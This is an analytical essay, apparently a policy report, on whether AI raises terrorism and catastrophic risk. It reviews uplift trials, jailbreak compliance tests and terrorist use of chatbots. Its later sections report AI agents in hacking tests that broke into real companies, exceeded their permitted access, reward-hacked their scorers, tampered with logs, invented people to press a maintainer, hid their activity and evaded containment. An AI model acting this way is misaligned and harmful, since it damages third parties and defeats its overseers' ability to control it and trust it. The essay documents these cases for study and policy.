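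However, Curveball wanted the war that his story helped to justify, whereas the companies are warning about their own product. A company that convinces Washington its models are dangerous risks delays, new rules or another order to withdraw them. Several executives have even endorsed slowing development, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), though that is easy to say while nobody is making them slow down. LeCun may also be right that strict licensing would suit the largest companies. Bergen thinks the alarm is more credible because it comes from industry leaders instead of politicians, but industry leaders have interests too.

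General warnings seem worth separating from specific ones. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies may exaggerate distant dangers and understate near ones, because talking about extinction in general does them little harm, while admitting a fault in next month's product does a lot.

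People who have left AI companies have less commercial reason to exaggerate the threat. One of them, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, says AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that Coxon doesn't explain what anyone should do about it. Coxon's departure removes one reason to distrust him, but it doesn't make his 2030 date more reliable.

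### What counterterrorism cost

Exaggerating a threat is expensive even when it doesn't lead to war. In 2008 Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared two aviation measures that the United States adopted after 2001. They assumed that attackers would otherwise kill about 300 people a year, roughly a repeat of September 11 every decade. They estimated that stronger cockpit doors cut that risk by about a sixth and saved 50 lives a year at an annual cost of $40 million, or $800,000 per life. They estimated that air marshals saved about five lives a year at an annual cost of $900 million, or $180 million per life. Regulators usually consider $1 million to $10 million per life reasonable.

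The percentages are judgements, and an air marshal may deter attacks that nobody hears about. Even so, the marshals would have to be nearly 20 times as effective to reach the top of the regulators' range. In a 2011 book, Mueller and Stewart applied the same test to all the extra spending on homeland security and found that very little of it could pass.

This method gives less clear answers about AI. If a safeguard costs $900 million a year and the government will pay up to $10 million per life saved, it has to save at least 90 lives a year. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth saves 100 lives a year on average, which is enough to justify its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves only ten, which is too few. Nobody can yet say which figure is closer, so cheap measures like the cockpit doors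 are better candidates for early funding. Repairing software flaws is probably one of them, since it also stops ordinary criminals.

Counterterrorism measures also deprived people of privacy and sometimes of freedom. For years after 2001 the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and for how long. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

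Watchlists caught innocent people. In 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by filling in a form wrongly. The government fought her case for years, and a court did not order a correction until 2014. A shared list of people banned from AI services would need a much faster way to fix mistakes.

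Privacy advocates see similar dangers in NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that the memorandum lacks the Biden framework's extra scrutiny for high-impact uses and its minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties but gives agencies no instructions for protecting them. It also objects that one passage refers to the privacy and liberties of "American citizens", although the law also protects many noncitizens.

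The Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military To Accelerate Use of AI While Protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the memorandum acknowledges the need to protect civil liberties. Agencies could have restored some safeguards in the policies they had to write by September. But an agency can change its own policy fairly quietly, and part of this policy is classified. After the phone records programme, it is reasonable to want the limits made public and written into law.

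### Testing the warnings

This history does not show that warnings about AI are false. The officials who exaggerated the threat from Iraq had underestimated al-Qaeda two years earlier, so their record gives reason to doubt their judgement both when they warn of a threat and when they discount one. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

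Kaufmann compared officials' claims with what disinterested experts would find plausible. That worked fairly well for Iraq, where specialists could dispute particular evidence. It works less well for AI, because many of the leading experts work for AI companies, and even experienced security practitioners disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI.

Measuring what models can do is more promising. Bergen cites a test of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 gave information about weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available. Other researchers can repeat a test like this and argue about its method, which nobody could do with Curveball's story.

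United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded anyway. Tests of AI models will help only if officials are willing to believe a reassuring result as well as an alarming one. The tests also measure only part of the risk, because they don't show how many people would try to use a model's answers or how many would succeed.

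## Does AI make mass-casualty terrorism likelier?

Terrorists have killed very few people with chemical and biological weapons. Peter Bergen reviews the record in his September 2026 article. Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and some of Japan's brightest young scientists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 13 people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the scientist the FBI blamed was a leading biological weapons researcher.

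Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The man who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. The group's successor, the Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters at its height and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas, but only at low concentrations. Police caught militants with plans for the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, and none had managed to use it.

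Omar Mateen, by contrast, had no training from any terrorist group. He shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

### Too difficult, or not worth the trouble

One explanation for this record is that plenty of groups wanted such weapons but lacked the skill or materials to make them. If so, AI is dangerous because it can supply much of the missing skill.

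The other explanation is that most terrorists have no good reason to bother. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, point out that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. These weapons are cheap and effective. A group that experiments with something new may waste its money, expose its members to the police or kill them by accident. Most groups also have supporters they want to keep, and a disease would kill them along with everyone else. On this view, terrorists will use AI to get better at what they already do.

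Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for cults and for people who want to destroy society instead of changing it. The FBI now has a category for the latter, "nihilistic violent extremists". They have no supporters to lose, so an easier route to a biological weapon might tempt them. Both explanations can therefore be true of different people. In the risk formula, AI mainly affects an attacker's chance of success, while preferences determine how many people try.

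The old cases cannot show which matters more, because they are few and nearly all came before AI models knew much biology. Aum's failure is also ambiguous. It suggests that scientific training isn't enough, so a novice who learned the basics from a chatbot would be roughly where Aum began. But a trained group whose experiments keep failing needs help finding out what went wrong, and models have become very good at answering such questions.

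### Tests on paper

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with other means, such as a search engine. RAND published one of the first experiments on uplift in 2024. Thirty-six people, working in small teams, planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference. Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. The chatbots sometimes refused to help and were much weaker than today's models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

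A demonstration from the same period left officials more worried. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a container of test tubes into a government building beside the White House in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. But Casagrande is a scientist who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, so his demonstration provided little evidence of what a novice could do.

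By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists at written questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

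Novices do much better on such questions with an AI model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that their accuracy a little more than tripled, from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

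AI models also help experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it asked PhD-level biologists to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The UK AI Security Institute has likewise found that models now answer biology questions better but still struggle to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

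### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with actual laboratory work. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

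Three of the tasks made up the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They devised this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance.

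The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against an enormous effect in mid-2025, but it does little to show that AI made no difference.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to build one, obtain the materials without attracting attention and join all the steps together. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the participants had agreed not to do.

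### Why good answers may not lead to success at the bench

Experts write most test questions, and they include the details a model needs. A novice may leave those details out because he doesn't know they matter, and he may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge that people get from practice, such as how to recognise by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

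Laboratory work also involves many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole attempt. If a procedure has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right, he will complete it about 11% of the time. A written test with an average score of 80% would make him look far more dangerous than he is. But if AI raised his chance at each step to 90%, he would complete the procedure about 35% of the time. So a model can answer single questions very well and still leave most novices unable to finish, and a modest further improvement could then let many more of them succeed.

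Designing a chemical or a virus is also much easier than making one. In 2022 a company that normally uses AI to look for safe drugs set its model to look for toxic chemicals instead, and had thousands of candidates within hours. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a terrorism scholar, replied that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would work. Drug companies produce similar lists, and few of the compounds on them are good enough to go into production. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University did make 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. The viruses do not cause disease in people, and the scientists had specialist laboratories and years of training.

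How far the need for hands-on skill protects us is now in dispute. Many people read the 2025 trial as proof that it does. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with RAND. They focused on how participants chose the right materials for one of the tasks, a step done at a computer.

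Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked. The original count was 56, but many of those people had asked for several materials and later used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, or 21%, which made poor lab technique look like the main problem. If those 12 were all among the 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make those mistakes.

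This considerably weakens the reassuring reading of the trial but doesn't reverse it, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers, and nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Aum does not fit this argument well, since its scientists had much more than basic skills. But they probably had few outsiders they could safely ask for advice, and a model could now provide it.

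### Whether models agree to help

A model that could provide dangerous information may refuse to do so. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports how 27 models responded to requests based on real terrorist uses. The non-profit graded almost 2,500 responses, about 90 per model, and compared them with what a competent person could find through web searches. Each request was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal.

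The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they began with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a search would easily find. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same technical request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

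Bergen cites the result that 15 of the models went beyond public information on weapons of mass destruction. However, a model counted if it did so in a single answer, and the category includes ordinary explosives. The test therefore shows that many models will help someone plan a conventional attack, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would help someone start an epidemic. It also measured only the models' answers, which no one tried to act on.

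Testing a model with single questions may also make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking. But *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users persuaded Claude and three other popular chatbots to help them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid.

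Hersman and Nelson argue that testing has become too narrow because companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect organised groups, states, chemical weapons and explosives. A model's virology score is a poor guide to its usefulness for a chemical attack, because the technical steps are different. They also suggest that someone who uses AI for a smaller attack today may be practising for a biological one. That is speculation, but their main point is sound, since nearly all the careful uplift research concerns biology even though few of the known attacks have involved it.

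### How terrorists have used AI

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in northeast Nigeria. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

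HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both factions used AI for much more than propaganda. Both had set up specialist AI units, which put questions to several companies' chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign operatives, some with links to the Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected leaders. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users found ways around the refusal or switched accounts.

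Former members said they had used AI to make their bombs more powerful and to learn how to attack in smaller, better-coordinated groups. One recalled an operation in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

The interviews record the recollections of former members, who cannot know how the group would have fared without AI. Juelich doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or to have measured how much it helped. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that terrorists are too conservative to adopt AI quickly. They support the other half of that argument, because the group used AI for guns, bombs and tactics. A few former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, though HSToday describes the group's use of AI as still conventional.

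Individual attackers have consulted chatbots too:

- In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself just before his vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, including to ask whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In May 2025 someone bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI says two suspects used an AI chat program in their planning, according to the AI Incident Database's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025).
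- The same month, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates, who survived. Court records showed that he had researched the attack with ChatGPT for nearly four months, according to SOFX, a news site.
- Before a deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025, a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, according to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. The Indian charge sheet reportedly says that the main suspect used YouTube as well.
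- In August 2026 police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he might have used AI to prepare it, as described in ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026).

Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, or a little over two per case. The count probably misses many cases, since the police don't always publish what they find on a suspect's phone. It also doesn't show that AI caused any of the deaths. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, so some attackers would have been among them even if the answers had been useless. Livelsberger, for example, was a Green Beret and surely could have learned about fireworks without AI.

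The most worrying known cases in biology involved scientists rather than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company considered risky, and it blocked them (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Risky research is not a weapons programme. But a trained scientist who decides to cause harm has a laboratory and legitimate suppliers and can spot a bad answer, so he may be more dangerous than the beginners whom most trials study.

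AI has probably already made terrorist attacks that kill dozens of people slightly more likely, because it gives would-be attackers some help with bombs and planning. Nobody has shown that it has yet raised the chance of an attack that kills thousands or more. The evidence that it could do so soon is stronger than it was a year ago, mainly because newer models give better advice.

### What result would settle the question

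A better laboratory trial could show how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success. It would use current models without safeguards, since attackers can download such models, and follow work on a harmless stand-in from obtaining materials to the finished product. It would also include trained biologists, whom no published laboratory trial of this kind seems to have tested. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need about 320 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. The trial would then be more than four times the size of the 2025 trial. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce the number of participants needed.

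If AI helped neither trained people nor novices in a trial of that size, the fear of AI-assisted pandemics would look much weaker, at least until the next generation of models. If AI doubled or tripled the number who finished, it would be hard to keep arguing that the need for laboratory skill keeps us safe.

Even a perfect trial could not show how many people will attempt a biological or chemical attack. That depends on whether terrorists change their habits, and the two explanations of their past behavior predict different things. If difficulty held them back, then as capable open-weight models spread, the police should find more biological or chemical plots, and the plots should be further along. If terrorists prefer what works, AI will turn up in more investigations, but the weapons will still be guns, knives and bombs. Discovering that one of Boko Haram's AI units had begun serious work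 on a biological weapon would be more informative than another high score by an AI model on a virology test.

Governments and AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI makes mass-casualty terrorism likelier, in case files and records of banned accounts. Each year they could publish how many people sought mass-casualty weapons and how far they got, without describing any methods. They would have to start soon, because nobody can tell whether attempts have risen without knowing how common they were before.

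## Can AI systems cause harm with no attacker behind them?

The uplift trials and terrorism cases all concern people who might want to kill. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents they were running had attacked real organisations without being told to. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests, with instructions to break into a target that was supposed to be fictional.

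### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent breaking into its systems and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", so it appears that nobody meant to commit the break-in.

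OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested several models' ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes, isolated computers for testing, without many of the safeguards in its public products. When agents got stuck, they reached the internet and began leaving each other messages, though they were supposed to work alone. Some then searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

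From 10 July the agents worked together against Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for its messaging platform. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also got into accounts on four other services. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own networks.

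OpenAI discovered the agents through a security alert on 19 July and went public only two days later. But in late May an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

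The six runs made up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
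- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. A much larger search later brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

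In October, Anthropic added a set of milder cases, some from its own internal use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server it should have left alone, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

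IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description". Claude left the form's name and contact fields blank. Anthropic considers the impact of the October cases minimal, which seems right, though a more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

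AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused.

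AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. Its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published its report a week later.

The Australian case took far longer to come out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent doing routine research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get private data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It waited until 10 September to tell the agency responsible for the portal, and did so by writing to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

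Staff at the agency first saw the email the next afternoon, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email, 14 weeks after the breach itself. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He also said that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government's handling added to it. The Super Intelligence Force has since told companies to report incidents, which may shorten such delays in the United States.

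So AI systems can harm people without an attacker, although the harm so far has been modest. Whether these cases count as loss of control depends on how promptly the operators could stop the agents. AISI and OpenAI both began shutting theirs down soon after an alert, but they took days to learn that there was anything to stop, and OpenAI took weeks to learn of the Medicare breach.

### Persistent tools or systems that resist limits

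One interpretation is that these agents were tools that kept trying when they should have given up, and that people had given them bad instructions. A lot of the evidence fits. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*).

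If this is right, better instructions and controls should help a great deal. When OpenAI later gave its model the instructions and software the company uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than 100-fold.

On the other interpretation, the incidents are early signs of systems that treat limits as obstacles. Several agents recognised that they had gone too far and carried on. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but returned to its goal. Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but this never led it to stop. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's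 agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Models learn partly by trial and error and are rewarded for success, but some find ways to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that during a training run that fed into the model, its agents increasingly probed for hidden files and the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

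Anthropic seems to have changed its view of its own incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. In September it reassessed the same incidents and found biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5, for example, noted early on that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself on thin evidence that the internet was a simulation.

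The first interpretation better explains why the agents acted as they did. Nearly everything they did, including the deception, served a task somebody had given them. But "poor instructions" makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. Nobody had told the Medicare agent to hack anything, and it had no fictional network to confuse with a real one, but it still broke in when it could not get the data it was looking for. A system whose training has made it persistent enough can work around limits without having goals of its own.

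Most of this evidence comes from organisations that were running the agents and have reputations to protect. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI chose those dates, which leave out most of the week in which the agents were breaking into its own networks. Evidence from that week might have shown more clearly how the agents behaved towards the people responsible for them.

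### RAND's study of extinction

None of these incidents came close to killing anyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined the opposite extreme in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to humanity's existence, and tried to disprove it. They worked out what an AI system would have to do to cause extinction by each of three routes.

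The first was nuclear war. Even if AI set off all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer and colleagues thought some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and the cold that followed, because humans are so numerous and live in so many places.

Engineered pathogens face a similar obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and AI would have to reach these survivors, many of them in isolated communities. The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate changing of the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, so AI would need to get enormous quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases manufactured without anyone stopping it.

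They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after society had collapsed. They could not show that any of the scenarios would definitely end in extinction, but they could not rule it out.

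This is only partly reassuring, because even a pandemic that killed half the world would not count as extinction. Most of the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey drew a similar distinction, taking loss of control seriously but putting the chance of extinction below 1%. Some of the obstacles could also shrink as robots take over more physical work.

The 2026 incidents are only slightly relevant, mainly to the third requirement. Mythos 5 invented people to get a stranger's help, but the stranger wasn't deceived. None of the incidents involved an agent that had the goal of killing people, controlled a weapon or could have run without human support.

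RAND's list also suggests that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity by accident, the way a laboratory might leak a virus. Each route requires sustained effort after the first disaster while survivors resist, so an AI system that caused extinction would itself be the attacker.

### How far the laboratory comparison goes

For incidents on the scale seen so far, a laboratory accident is a better comparison than a terrorist attack. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS because their laboratory had worked with virus it wrongly believed it had inactivated. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died. Nobody intended harm, and the mistake was much like Anthropic's mistaken belief that its tests were not connected to the internet.

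Research itself created the danger in both settings. Gain-of-function experiments can produce a more dangerous virus inside a laboratory. Companies and AISI switch off safeguards to learn how well a model can hack, and then have a model that is good at hacking running on their computers without those safeguards. Biosecurity reviewers are used to weighing that kind of danger, but a counterterrorism agency looking for hostile people would have had no reason to visit OpenAI or AISI.

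The number of accidents also depends on how much people use a technology, not on how many enemies they have. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are a rate of about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, agents doing 10 million similar tasks a year would cause roughly 425 break-ins. The real figure for public use should be much lower, because Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked these actions, but even a very low rate matters when there are enough tasks.

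The comparison with a virus fails when somebody tries to stop the agent. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, and reward hacking is somewhat similar, since training favours whatever succeeds. But a virus cannot plan, examine the laboratory's defences or lie to the staff. In AISI's test, after people publicly challenged its code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, as a spy might.

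OpenAI's security team closed one of the agents' routes to the internet, removed stolen credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had been using for messages. By 8 July, agents had found other ways to reach the internet and had set up a new message board. They may not have known that anyone was trying to stop them, but the fixes still lasted a few days at most, whereas a similar repair would have ended a laboratory leak.

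A more hopeful difference is that agents, unlike viruses, sometimes stop themselves. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join in. Anthropic's newest model gave up its attack once it decided that the target was real. Developers can try to train agents to show this restraint, which is impossible with a pathogen.

### What evidence would decide

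Researchers could start by rerunning a solvable version of AISI's challenge without the pressures that the first interpretation blames, giving the model clear limits and permission to give up. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the rate fell almost to zero, the laboratory comparison would look right, and good procedures would probably prevent most of the harm. If it stayed near one in five, the operators would be facing something more like an adversary.

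A small test would not be enough. If researchers saw no bad behaviour in 43 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. They would need around 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that it was below 1%.

In a second experiment, researchers would tell a random half of the agents that someone was watching and let the rest believe that nobody was. A virus would behave the same way in both conditions. But if agents broke the rules mainly when they thought nobody was watching, and hid the evidence, a defender would have to treat them much as counterintelligence officers treat an employee they don't fully trust. The result could be hard to interpret, because agents may suspect that the situation is a test. AISI could not determine when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real.

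Real incidents can supply evidence that experiments can't. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. Investigators should look especially closely at ordinary work such as the Medicare task. If agents break in and hide the evidence when nobody has asked them to hack anything, it will be much harder to attribute the behaviour to the design of the tests.

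## Can AI be contained the way pathogens and weapons materials are?

Controls on pathogens and weapons materials are based on the assumption that a dangerous ability depends on something scarce. A country needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a nuclear bomb, and making either takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide. Governments can therefore slow the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding and counting the material. Smallpox virus is even scarcer, since only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it.

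AI depends on scarce resources at only some stages. A company needs a huge number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can download them. The table compares AI with terrorism and dangerous pathogens on six features that affect how well controls work.

| | Terrorism | Dangerous pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a physical material to control? | Partly: explosives and guns, but not knives or cars | Yes: samples and made-to-order DNA | Chips and data centres for building a frontier model; very little for running a small downloaded one |
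| How easily can people copy it? | Methods spread online, but materials don't | A sample grows, given skill and equipment | Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly |
| Who owns it? | Ordinary people and businesses | Governments, universities and companies, though many pathogens also occur in nature | A few companies own the frontier models; anyone can hold an open-weight model |
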